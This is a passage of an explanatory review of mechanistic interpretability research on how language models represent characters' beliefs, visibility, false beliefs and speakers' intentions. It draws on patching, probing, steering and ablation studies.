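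| Information in the copied vector | Where it leads in the first story | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The word "tea" | directly to the output | tea |
| The names "Carla" and "cup" | Carla's drink | coffee |
| The label "first drink" | the drink that comes first | beer |

Copying the vector in layers 34 to 52 made the model consistently answer "beer". The model had not given that answer in either original run, so the patch cannot simply have carried over an answer. A pointer based on Carla's name would have left the answer as "coffee". After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea" in all 80 cases, because the model had already fetched the word.

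A whole vector contains much besides the pointer, so Prakash and colleagues also looked for a smaller subspace that has the same effect. They collected vectors from 500 examples, computed the main directions in which these vary, and trained a mask to select a few of them. The patched vector was then

h_new = P h_c + (I − P) h_o

where h_o comes from the original run, h_c comes from the second run, and P keeps only the selected directions. Swapping this subspace gave the same two results, "beer" in the earlier range of layers and "tea" in the later one.

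The experiment shows less clearly when the binding lookback ends. The IDs of Carla and the cup in the second story are "first character, first object", and that combination also leads to "beer" in the first story. A patch at the start of the range would therefore have the same effect whether the colon contained the drink's number or still contained the IDs needed to find it.

### Testing the earlier steps

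To test the binding step, the researchers used a second story with the same characters, containers and drinks but the two sentences in the opposite order. They copied the vector at "beer" in one story to "beer" in the other, and did the same for "coffee". In both stories the beer is Bob's and the coffee is Carla's, so if these vectors linked the drinks to names, copying them should have changed nothing.

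Instead, the model answered "beer" for Carla's cup, most consistently when the swap was in layers 33 to 38. The beer came second in the other story, so its vector had the address "second character, second object", which matched the pointer for Carla and the cup.

To test the numbering step, the researchers returned to the story in which Carla comes first and pours tea. They copied the vectors at the characters and containers, for example from "Carla" to "Carla", which changed the ordering IDs at those tokens. If the model copies each ID to both an address and a pointer, this should not change the answer, because the two copies change together and still match. As expected, the patch rarely changed the answer to "beer". But when the researchers also kept the vectors at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and patches in layers 20 to 34 made the model answer "beer". The effect depended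 on keeping the drinks fixed, which mere disruption of the model would not explain.

All these experiments change the vectors that attention heads read, not the queries and keys that the heads compute from them. They are good evidence that the labels determine the answer, but it is partly an inference that the model matches pointers with addresses. Prakash and colleagues also found that the query matrices of attention heads in later layers align with the subspace of the answer pointer. Their account predicts this alignment, but it is only a correlation.

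*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a more direct test of matching by attention, in a model that processes both images and text. Patching the queries and keys of a group of attention heads together moved a pointer in 95.0% of cases. Because the model and the task were different, this result makes it more plausible that models use the same kind of matching for beliefs, but doesn't confirm it.

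None of the steps so far is specific to beliefs. The model could use the same two lookbacks to work out what Carla poured into the cup, because in these stories her belief about her own container is always true. The model has to do more when one character learns from watching another.

### When one character can see another

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer about Bob and the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. At the sentence about who can see whom, the model creates a visibility ID that represents the relation between the observer and the person observed. One copy stays at that sentence as an address, and another moves to the question as a pointer. The payload then lets the model include Carla's action in Bob's beliefs.

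To test this, the researchers took a story in which one character cannot see what the other does and copied in vectors from another story in which the character can. They then checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen.

| Where they copied the vectors | Layers in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| Question and answer tokens | after 31 |
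| Both | from about 10 onwards |

From layer 24 to layer 31, neither of the first two patches worked alone, but copying both sets of vectors together did. The visibility lookback would explain this. By layer 24 the model has already made both copies of the ID, so a patch at the visibility sentence changes only the address, a patch at the question changes only the pointer, and either patch alone leaves the two mismatched. After layer 31 the payload has reached the question, so the address no longer matters.

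The gap may also have a simpler explanation. If the model moves information from the visibility sentence to the question gradually, over several layers, a patch at either place would replace only part of it. Neither patch would be enough, even if the model used no pointer or address. The evidence for the visibility lookback is therefore weaker than for the answer lookback, where the model gave an answer that would be expected only if it used a pointer.

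The payload's meaning is also uncertain. Prakash and colleagues think it is probably the ordering ID of the observed character, which would let the model look up what that character did. They tested this with attention knockout, the method Geva and colleagues used to study factual recall. They blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, then restored it one layer at a time.

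Blocking attention made the patches less effective even after layer 15, when the characters' ordering IDs should already be in place. The model therefore seems to retrieve something else that matters from the earlier text at the visibility sentence. But the researchers describe their interpretation of the payload as speculation. In a story with only two people, the ID for Carla would have the same effect as a signal that meant "the other person" or "Bob knows about both containers".

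### Other models and other stories

Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B and found the same mechanism, so it is not unique to one model or model family. They lacked the computing power to search for the smaller subspaces in these two models, so the evidence there comes from swapping whole vectors.

They also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, which does include false beliefs. In one example, the right answer was "almond milk", the second of two states in the story. They replaced the vector at the final token with one from an unrelated story, where the right answer was "thrilling plot", the first of two states. Patching in layers 33 to 51 made the model answer "oat milk", the first state in the original story, and patching after layer 59 made it answer "thrilling plot". These ranges are close to those for the restaurant stories. The visibility experiments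 gave a similar pattern too, with effects up to layer 17 at the visibility sentence and after layer 26 at the question.

The researchers call this evidence preliminary, because BigToM's stories did not allow them to repeat every experiment. The pointer contains the number of the right state in both datasets, but they found that this information lies in different subspaces, so an intervention on the pointer's subspace in the restaurant stories would probably not work in BigToM. Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs, by contrast, carried over from one task to another.

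In a story with only two drinks, a model that does not choose "coffee" can only choose "beer", so stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks are a useful check. All three models could answer questions about these stories when they had no visibility statements, and patching in Qwen2.5-14B again supported the binding and answer lookbacks. With visibility statements, none of the models answered consistently well, so the researchers did not test the visibility lookback. It is therefore still unclear what that lookback's payload represents. Testing it with a third character might have shown whether the payload identifies the person observed.

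Longer stories probably require more than ordering IDs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the lookback experiments used very small contexts and always asked for the last item in a group, such as the drink. In longer lists, models also rely on names and direct pointers to the answer. They still look back to an earlier token, but the pointer contains different information. The account of Bob and Carla may therefore describe the general method correctly but not all the labels that a model uses in a novel or a long conversation.

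The stories also always state who can see whom. In most stories, a reader has to infer this from details such as a closed door or a character leaving the room. Some texts are even more explicit and state what a character believes. The model then needs no lookback to derive the belief, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*.

### Beliefs about beliefs

CausalToM asks only what Bob or Carla believes about a container, not what Bob thinks Carla believes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that even much newer models do badly when several perspectives matter. The researchers first had to solve a problem with existing tests: a question can mention several perspectives without requiring a model to keep them apart. For example, "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" mentions four, but if all four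 people watched the cake's last move together, that one event gives the answer. In one published test, only 2.5% of the questions with four perspectives depended on four different events.

You and colleagues therefore wrote questions in which each added perspective depends on a different event. Without special prompting, four leading models averaged 73.5% on questions about one person's belief and 20.0% on those with four perspectives. GPT-6 Sol did best, but its score fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. People, who were not allowed to reread the stories, got only about 9% right when there were four or five perspectives.

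When models answered incorrectly, they often used evidence from the story that suited a simpler question with fewer perspectives. For example, they used evidence about what Amy thinks Ben thinks when the question also included Carol and Dan. Causal interventions linked these errors to the retrieval of that evidence.

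## How belief is kept apart from reality

In the stories about Bob and Carla, a character had either a true belief about a container or no belief about it. A false belief is harder to represent because the text gives two values for the same thing. For example, the marble is in the box, but Sally believes it is in the basket. A model has to represent both locations and choose between them depending on whether the question is about Sally's belief or where the marble actually is.

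### Reading two points of view

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tested whether a model's activations can be used to read both what a character believes and what is true. In one of the BigToM stories they used, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. After each story, the researchers added a statement about what is in the pitcher and labeled it twice, once for whether it is true and once for whether Noor believes it.

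| Noor sees the swap | Statement: the pitcher contains ... | True according to Noor | True in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | no | yes |
| no | oat milk | yes | no |

Linear probes were trained on the output of each attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct, at the last token of the prompt. Probes on many heads outside the first few layers accurately predicted what was true in reality. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but reached over 80% accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers. On some heads, a single probe could predict both reality and Noor's belief.

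Suppose a head carried only two separate facts: whether the statement names almond milk and whether Noor saw the swap. Noor agrees with the statement when both answers are yes or both are no. As with the black and white discs in Othello-GPT, no linear probe can get all four combinations right from these two facts. It can get at most three right, or 75% if the combinations are equally common. The 80% figure matters because heads above this limit probably carry something closer to the belief itself, although the margin is small and the researchers had many heads to choose from.

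### Steering towards a false belief

To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues steered the outputs of the heads with the best probes in Mistral and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. They then asked what the character believes, offering two answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Both" is the percentage of stories for which the model answered correctly both when the character saw the change and when the character did not.

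| Direction added | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "true in reality" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "true for the character, false in reality" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

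Without steering, Mistral usually answered false-belief questions with what was actually true. Steering it along the direction that combines both labels doubled its score on these questions and nearly doubled the share of stories it got right in both versions. DeepSeek's score on false-belief questions also rose sharply, from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories it got right in both versions hardly changed. So steering mainly made DeepSeek attribute false beliefs more often, including to characters who had seen what happened.

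Pushing towards "true for the character" alone had almost no effect, even though a probe can read that label. This is another case where a direction can be used to detect something but not to control it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the stronger signal for reality overpowers the signal for the character's belief.

The combined direction also improved performance somewhat on other questions. When the models had to predict what the character would do, the share of stories they got right in both versions rose from 26% to 33% in Mistral and from 31% to 37% in DeepSeek. When they had to infer the belief from the character's action, the share rose from 16% to 22% in Mistral but did not rise in DeepSeek.

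### Model size, fine-tuning and wording

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the probing to 12 Pythia and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It used the same kind of story but probed the residual stream instead of individual attention heads.

Their probes for reality were accurate from the first layers onwards and reached 95% even in the smallest Pythia model. A model that small probably doesn't follow the story, so predicting this label may require little understanding of it. In the story about Noor, for example, the milk in the pitcher is the last one the text mentions.

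The probes for the character's belief did poorly in the early layers and improved in the middle ones. Their accuracy reached about 80% in Llama 2 13B but only about 60% in Pythia 12B, which was trained on roughly a seventh as much text. Fine-tuning for conversation raised accuracy by up to 29% in Llama 2 7B, putting it above the untuned 13B model, but made little difference in the 70B model. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to chance, so the probes were not simply memorising examples.

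They also changed the prompt in four ways that should not affect what Noor believes:

- adding ten random tokens to the statement
- adding a second, irrelevant statement
- specifying that the statement refers to the end of the story
- stating what Noor believed at the beginning

They expected the first two to make the belief harder to read and the last two to make it easier. Some of the neutral changes lowered accuracy, and *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that even changes expected to help affected the representations. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the representation of reality remained fairly stable. Random tokens had also made a city's location harder for Gurnee and Tegmark to read, so this part of the brittleness is not specific to beliefs.

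Bortoletto and colleagues also improved the models' answers by steering them with the mean difference in activations between correct and incorrect completions. This method does not require training probes for individual attention heads, and Llama 2 70B has 5,120 of them.

### One subspace for the colour, another for the question

The probes show that both values are present, but not how the model selects one. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a July 2026 preprint by Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han, investigates this with texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The belief and reality sentences appear in random order. Models without instruction training often repeated the last colour, so the researchers put a few worked examples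 before each text.

Distributed alignment search revealed two subspaces with different functions. One, called the value slot, holds a colour. The other, called the router, is at the last token of the question and determines whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one.

The researchers trained a subspace, called the value subspace, on questions about belief. When they copied its contents from a text with a different colour, the model's answer changed to that colour. They then tested the same subspace on questions about reality. They measured transfer as the effect on reality questions divided by the effect on belief questions, after subtracting the effect of a random subspace. For example, if a swap changed 100% of the belief answers and 90% of the reality answers, and random swaps changed none, transfer would be 0.90.

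Transfer, averaged over both directions, was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B. It was 0.94 in the Qwen model when the texts were about materials instead of colours. The subspace therefore appears to encode the value but not whether it belongs to Anna's belief or to the real cup.

To test the second subspace, the selector, the researchers copied it from a text about another object in another colour. For example, that text might say that Ben believes the hat is green, while the prompt about Anna's cup is "The cup is", which the models normally complete with the real colour, red.

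| What the copied subspace contains | Answer |
|---|---|
| The colour from the donor text | green |
| A signal to answer with the believed value | blue |
| Nothing that the model uses | red |

The answer changed to the believed colour in 100% of cases and never to the donor's colour. Copying from a text about reality made the models answer belief questions with the real colour, also in every case. Both results held for all three model families, with 90 test items for each model. As in the lookback experiment that produced "beer", the patch can't have copied the answer from the donor text.

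Different subspaces select belief and reality, so the selector is not a single switch with two settings. The two subspaces are nearly at right angles, and using the wrong one had at most 0.28 of the effect of using the right one. In Mistral and OLMo, the figure was close to zero, well under the limit of 0.30 that the researchers had set before testing those models.

### Removing the selector

Copying a subspace between texts might change a model's answers even if the model does not use that subspace in an ordinary run. Steele and colleagues therefore removed the selector's subspace from the vector at the end of the question, without replacing it. In OLMo-2-7B, this reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2.2% on reality questions. Removing the other selector's subspace or a random one of the same size changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

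The answers also shifted towards the other colour in the text. If the removal had merely damaged the vector, the mistakes would probably have been more varied. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar result, with belief answers falling from 60% to 0% and reality answers from 77% to 2%, but it was much less reliable to begin with.

In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, a selector trained on texts with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't detect only the word "believes". Still, each of these phrases introduces somebody's opinion. The selector might track which sentence to take the colour from, without representing anything about what a belief is.

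*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion to the belief study, reports that selection works in much the same way for contexts that involve no belief, such as a flower that is red in reality and purple in a portrait. A subspace trained to control one kind of context also controlled others, including beliefs, the past and hypothetical situations, with a transfer of 0.71 to 0.89 across three model families. These models had only about 3 billion parameters. In the belief study, the researchers concluded that models of this size could not reliably handle conflicts between belief and reality, so the result needs confirming in larger models.

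### Stated and inferred beliefs

In the texts about Anna's cup, the model can read what she believes directly from the text. Sally's belief is different, because the reader has to infer it from what she saw. Steele and colleagues compared the two cases using texts like these:

- **Stated:** Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is ...
- **Inferred:** Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol thinks the cup is ...

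The right answer is "blue" both times. When the researchers changed the second text so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, the answer changed to Ben's colour in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% for the 14B model and 99.5% for Mistral. When they added a sentence about who saw whom to the first text, Qwen's answers never changed and Mistral's stayed the same in 95% of cases.

The models nevertheless seem to represent stated and inferred beliefs in overlapping subspaces. In the models without instruction training, a value subspace trained on either kind of belief also controlled the other, with a transfer of 0.74 to 0.97. However, the two subspaces share only about three of their eight dimensions, and in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, transfer from stated to inferred beliefs was only 0.47.

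Steele and colleagues propose that a stated belief enters the value subspace directly, while an inferred one arrives through the visibility lookback that Prakash and colleagues described. They did not trace that lookback themselves. They changed the text and found that the answer depends on what Carol saw, but this does not show how the model works it out. A model could also get the answer by finding the painter Carol saw and repeating that painter's colour, without representing that Carol has a belief.

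When a character sees something that contradicts their stated belief, GPT-4o mini does not always favour either what the character saw or what the text says they believe. The study could examine only this model's answers. If the character saw someone repaint an object, the model gave the new colour in 91% of cases. If the character missed the repainting, it gave the colour stated in the original belief in 84%. When the text repeated the original belief after the repainting, the model always gave the originally stated colour.

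They also have preliminary results on beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks about the cup. In one Qwen model, these nested beliefs used the same value subspace as simple beliefs, with a transfer of 0.90 in one direction and 1.00 in the other. A second Qwen model had a separate selector for nested beliefs. If this sharing of the value subspace holds more widely, a model could handle nested beliefs without a new place to store the value for each level.

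### A perfect probe in the wrong place

A probe's accuracy can mislead, as an example in the preprint shows. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers trained a probe to tell whether a colour word belonged to the sentence about belief or the one about reality. It was right 100% of the time in layers 1 to 28, while a control with shuffled labels stayed near chance. The probe's accuracy alone would suggest that the model separates belief from reality at the colour word.

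But the value subspace found there affects both kinds of answer about equally, so it can't select between them. The probe's success is also unsurprising, because the model processes "Anna believes" before "blue", and attention can copy information about those words to the colour's position.

A researcher who intervened only on the value subspace would find no difference between belief and reality, and might make the opposite mistake of concluding that the model doesn't distinguish them. The difference appears only when the model processes the question. Zhu and colleagues' probes also leave it uncertain where the model chooses between belief and reality, although their steering results show that some of the information they found can affect the answer.

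### Weak points in the evidence for a selector

These texts all come from a few templates with short names, everyday objects and four colours. The interventions on beliefs used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Qwen2.5-7B answered the unmodified questions well enough for the analysis in only one of five samples of texts, while the 14B model did so in all five.

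One control failed. Copying in the belief selector from a donor text should change nothing when the question already asks about belief, but in the Qwen models it partly disrupted the answers. In Mistral, the answer stayed the same in 66.7% of cases, but it also stayed the same in 63.3% of cases after a random swap, so the test was inconclusive. Steele and colleagues attribute the problem to donor texts that push the model slightly outside its normal states. The removal experiment is especially important because it doesn't use donor texts.

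The location of the value subspace is also less certain than that of the selector. In one part of the preprint, the researchers say they made the swaps at the answer token, and in another part, at the value token. If they made them at the answer token, where the model is about to answer, it would be less surprising that one subspace serves both questions, because the model has to represent a colour there whichever question it is answering.

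### Knowing what someone wants and ignoring it

A model can also represent something about a person without acting on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. In one version, the sender is proud of it and wants recognition, and in the other, the sender asks for blunt criticism. Both versions end with the same words, and a probe reads the activations just before the model replies.

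The probe identified what the sender wanted with 100% accuracy in six models from four families. Kwon always tested it on phrasings that were not in its training data, and a classifier that only counted words scored 48% on these, about the same as guessing. When the message only implied the intention, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, the probe scored 87 to 95% and the word-counting classifier scored 65%.

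The models did not always respond accordingly. The table shows how often they replied to the proud senders without offering feedback, before and after steering.

| Model | Normal reply | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The clear failures are limited to the first three models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the intention was perfectly readable at layer 24, but steering there had no clear effect. Steering worked from layer 28 onwards. Kwon acknowledges that many features, including ones the model uses, become readable several layers before steering on them works, so this gap does not prove that the model discards the information.

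Steering with the mean difference, which was the better direction in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, failed at layer 24, while steering with a direction from a probe worked at layer 30. Because both the direction and the layer differed, it is unclear which mattered.

What the steering changed is also debatable. When Kwon applied it to messages that explicitly asked for criticism, the two smaller Qwen models almost stopped giving any. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7%. The direction therefore looks like one for withholding feedback. Kwon argues against this because the direction is nearly at right angles to one computed from the replies alone. But a direction that represented the sender's wishes should have left the requested criticism in place. In a further test of whether people wanted support or solutions, random directions steered the replies about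 as well as the learned one.

Telling the model what the sender wanted worked nearly as well as steering, raising Qwen2.5-3B's score to 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%. In *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark of how well models help users with mistaken beliefs, prompting models to consider the user's mental state generally improved their solutions. Whether such a prompt helps seems to depend on its wording and the task.

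### CoSToM and the negotiators

Li, Shi and Deng (2026) open *CoSToM* with a similar failure in negotiation, in which a model correctly answers that the other party wants firewood, then offers water. They used two copies of a model to find out where it represents what speakers want, believe and intend. The first copy read a dialogue, and the researchers inserted the activations from one of its layers into the second copy, which answered questions about the speakers.

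Li, Shi and Deng found that activations from early layers worked best. When Llama 3 8B had to identify what one negotiator wanted, accuracy was 41% with activations from layer 2, 8% from layer 15 and 2% from layer 24. They conclude that models represent mental states mainly in their early layers and lose them in later layers. This seems to conflict with the results of Bortoletto and colleagues, who could read characters' beliefs best from the middle layers onwards.

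The method may explain the difference. Activations from layer 0 gave 37%, almost as much as those from layer 2, although the first copy had hardly begun to process the dialogue at that point. The second copy probably computed the answer itself from activations that were still close to the original text. This can also happen with Patchscopes.

They then trained small additions to the early layers of the first copy, using dialogues with labelled mental states, so that the second copy would answer the questions correctly. The second copy then wrote the next line of the negotiation from the improved activations. Human judges scored from 0 to 1 how well the replies took the other person's mental state into account. The average rose from 0.165 to 0.485 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.14 to 0.565 for Qwen2.5-7B. When they also trained additions across all the layers of the second copy on the same data,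 the averages were only 0.31 and 0.235.

The training supplied the right answers for 1,335 negotiation examples, so the models may have improved because they learned to infer mental states better. The improvement therefore does not show that they had been failing to use information they already represented. Before training, Llama 3 8B identified the negotiators' desires correctly in only 40 to 45% of cases and their beliefs in 20 to 27%, so many of its bad offers may have come from misjudging what the other person wanted.

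## Whether social reasoning has machinery of its own

A model that keeps Anna's belief about the cup apart from the cup's real colour may be using components that deal only with minds, or components that do many other things too. People have a set of brain regions that become active when they infer someone's mental state, with or without language, as *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes. Nothing in a transformer's design requires a similar division of labour. There are three main possibilities:

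- **Dedicated components.** Some weights, units or attention heads work on mental states and on little else.
- **A shared social model.** The same components serve many social tasks, such as inferring a belief and recognising that a remark is ironic.
- **General machinery.** The components handle anything that can differ from reality, including photographs, fiction and the past. Beliefs are just one example.

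Test scores cannot show which of the three hypotheses is right, and neither can differences between scores, such as the higher scores for social than for physical questions on EWoK. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) points out that "having" theory of mind can mean either attributing mental states or attributing them in a particular way. The three hypotheses concern the second meaning, since they are about how a model attributes mental states.

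### The outdated photograph

Neuroscientists use stories about outdated photographs as a control, to separate reasoning about minds from reasoning about anything that no longer matches reality. For example, suppose someone photographs Sally's marble in the basket, and Anne then moves it to the box. The photograph still shows the marble in the basket, so it is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief, but understanding it doesn't require reasoning about a mind.

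The hypotheses predict different results when researchers remove the components that a model uses for false beliefs:

| Hypothesis | False beliefs | Irony and hints | Outdated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated components | worse | little change | little change |
| Shared social model | worse | worse | little change |
| General machinery | worse | worse only if the task involves a mismatch with reality | worse |

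In all three cases, the model should still be able to read and copy ordinary text. If it cannot, it may be failing the false-belief questions because it no longer follows the story.

### A tiny fraction of the weights

*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for dedicated components. A revised version appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's weights made its answers to theory-of-mind questions much worse. Petrova (2025) described these weights as primarily dedicated to social reasoning in the news report *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*.

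To choose the weights, Wu and colleagues measured how sensitive the model's error was to each one:

sensitivity of weight i = average of gᵢ² over the examples

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. If the slopes on two examples are 3 and −1, the sensitivity is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Squaring prevents slopes with opposite signs from cancelling.

They calculated this for stories modelled on Kosinski's tasks and selected the most sensitive weights in each matrix. They did the same for ordinary web text and dropped any weight selected both times. They then set each remaining selected weight to the average of the other weights in its matrix. The selected fraction was 0.003% for Llama 3 8B, at most about 240,000 of its 8 billion weights.

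The table shows some of the results. The first score averages eight kinds of story, including versions where the character's belief is true. The second covers only false beliefs about a container's contents. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | All stories | False beliefs about contents | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62% → 49% | 66% → 32% | 6.1 → 7.5 |
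| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 61% → 52% | 88% → 96% | 8.3 → 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% → 43% | 55% → 25% | 6.9 → 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 38% → 38% | 19% → 55% | 7.5 → 8.2 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 62% → 63% | 74% → 73% | 7.8 → 7.7 |

The damage was not specific to false beliefs. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct both improved on questions where a character has a false belief about a container's contents, while Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 41% to 17% on the version where the character looks inside. A model that had lost the ability to represent beliefs should not improve on the questions that most depend on it.

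Changing the same number of random weights had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because most weights matter little for any task. A more informative control would apply the same selection method to another task, such as questions about outdated photographs. The researchers also tried changing many different fractions of the weights, from 0.0002% to 0.005%, and reported the one that lowered each model's theory-of-mind score the most, which makes the drops look larger.

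### From word order to beliefs

Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way these models represent word order. All the models they tested except Jamba use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key. The angle is the token's position multiplied by a speed specific to that pair. When an attention head compares a query with a key, the difference between their rotations depends only on how far apart the two tokens are.

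For example, suppose a pair rotates by 10° per token, and the query and key are identical before rotation, both with length one. If they are six tokens apart, the angle between them after rotation is 60°, and their dot product falls from 1 to 0.5. At 1° per token, it falls only to 0.99. Slowly rotating pairs can therefore match words over longer distances.

In models with RoPE, the queries and keys tend to be largest at a few of these rotation speeds. The selected weights clustered around the same speeds, so changing those weights disrupted the comparisons between words.

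One consequence was that some attention shifted to other tokens from the first token, where many heads put most of their attention regardless of the text. At positions where this happened, the average angle between the query and the first token's key grew from 66.5° to 69.2°, and both vectors became slightly shorter. Together, these changes reduced their dot product by about a fifth. In one example, a head that normally attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas.

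General comprehension declined too. The models became worse at repeating a text word for word, especially a longer one, and most lost accuracy on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects. The losses were larger in business ethics, moral scenarios and logical fallacies than in mathematics or global facts. Wu and colleagues interpret this pattern as a link to theory of mind, but spotting a logical fallacy doesn't require attributing a belief to anyone. The subjects with larger losses may depend more on close reading.

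Jamba, which combines attention with a different kind of layer and has no RoPE, is an exception. Wu and colleagues found no small set of weights whose change lowered its theory-of-mind score. It also repeated longer texts poorly, yet scored as well on the stories as many other models. A model can therefore answer these questions without copying text accurately, and the other models' sensitivity to changes in a few weights probably reflects how they handle word order.

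This result is evidence for general machinery that is more basic than a mechanism for beliefs and photographs. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, similarly suggests in a Stevens Institute of Technology press release that models make social inferences using patterns for tracking word positions and relationships between words.

### Units that respond to beliefs

Other researchers have looked for components of language models that respond to beliefs. In 2023, Mohsen Jamali and colleagues compared language models with single neurons in the human dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in reasoning about other people. Some of these neurons respond differently to true and false beliefs, and the researchers found units in language models that do the same. The responses were more closely related to task performance in larger models.

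This resemblance does not show that the units are dedicated to reasoning about minds. In a false-belief story, something changes without the character's knowledge, so a unit could be responding to any mismatch between an outdated representation and reality. If so, it should also respond to a story about an outdated photograph.

Functional localisation includes this kind of control. In brain research, people read stories about false beliefs and closely matched stories that don't require reasoning about minds, and researchers look for regions that are more active during the first kind. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted the method to language models. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the search with many more stories, reports that AlKhamissi's team did not find strong evidence for theory-of-mind units.

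Tsvilodub and colleagues used 1,400 items that GPT-5 wrote in the style of materials from brain studies. In one control story, a bus company changes a departure time after printing the timetable, and the question is what the printed timetable shows. Other items involved bargaining games, moral responsibility and what a speaker intends to communicate.

They recorded each number in the output of every layer just before the model answered. For each of these units, they compared the average on the target stories (T) with the average on the control stories (C):

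t = (mean_T − mean_C) / √(s_T²/n_T + s_C²/n_C)

where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of stories. Suppose that a unit averages 2.0 on 100 belief stories and 1.5 on 100 control stories, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Then t = 0.5/√0.02, or about 3.5, which would be unusual if the unit did not distinguish between the two. The researchers selected units with statistically significant differences, up to 1% of the total, and set them to zero. For comparison, they also removed an equal number of units that responded almost identically to both kinds of story.

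### Beliefs and what speakers mean

Tsvilodub and colleagues asked whether these units also matter for pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For instance, someone who says "What lovely weather" during a storm is probably being ironic. They first compared 48 open-weight models on tests of theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning. The scores correlated at 0.68, and a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatic score better than its general language score did.

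They also classified the theory-of-mind tests by seven categories from developmental psychology:

- beliefs
- intentions
- desires
- emotions
- knowledge
- percepts, or what someone can see or otherwise perceive
- non-literal communication

The percepts category best predicted how well models would do on a test. However, the last category covers much of what pragmatic tests measure, so some of the correlation between the two abilities may come from how the researchers defined them.

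They then removed the localised units from 20 models. Averaged over models and types of story, performance fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics, with estimated effects of 0.25 and 0.30. If these are log odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, an effect of 0.25 would lower accuracy from 60% to about 54%. But removing the unresponsive units also lowered performance. The effect of removing the localised units was larger by only 0.06 on theory of mind and 0.07 on pragmatics, or between one and two percentage points in the same example.

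The similar effects on both abilities are evidence for a shared social model rather than components dedicated to beliefs. However, the units may not be specifically social. Removing them did not clearly lower performance on general language tests, but the researchers also could not establish that the units mattered more for pragmatics than for general language. Removing them also affected entity tracking, such as following which object is in which box, about as much as it affected the social tasks.

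The effect also depended on which stories were used to find the units. Disabling units found with stories about false beliefs or bargaining games clearly did more damage than disabling unresponsive units. This was not true of units found with stories about speakers' intentions, although a shared social model would make those units especially likely to matter for pragmatics. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe their evidence for shared machinery as suggestive, and the entity-tracking result fits general machinery at least as well.

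### Whether emotion explains better answers

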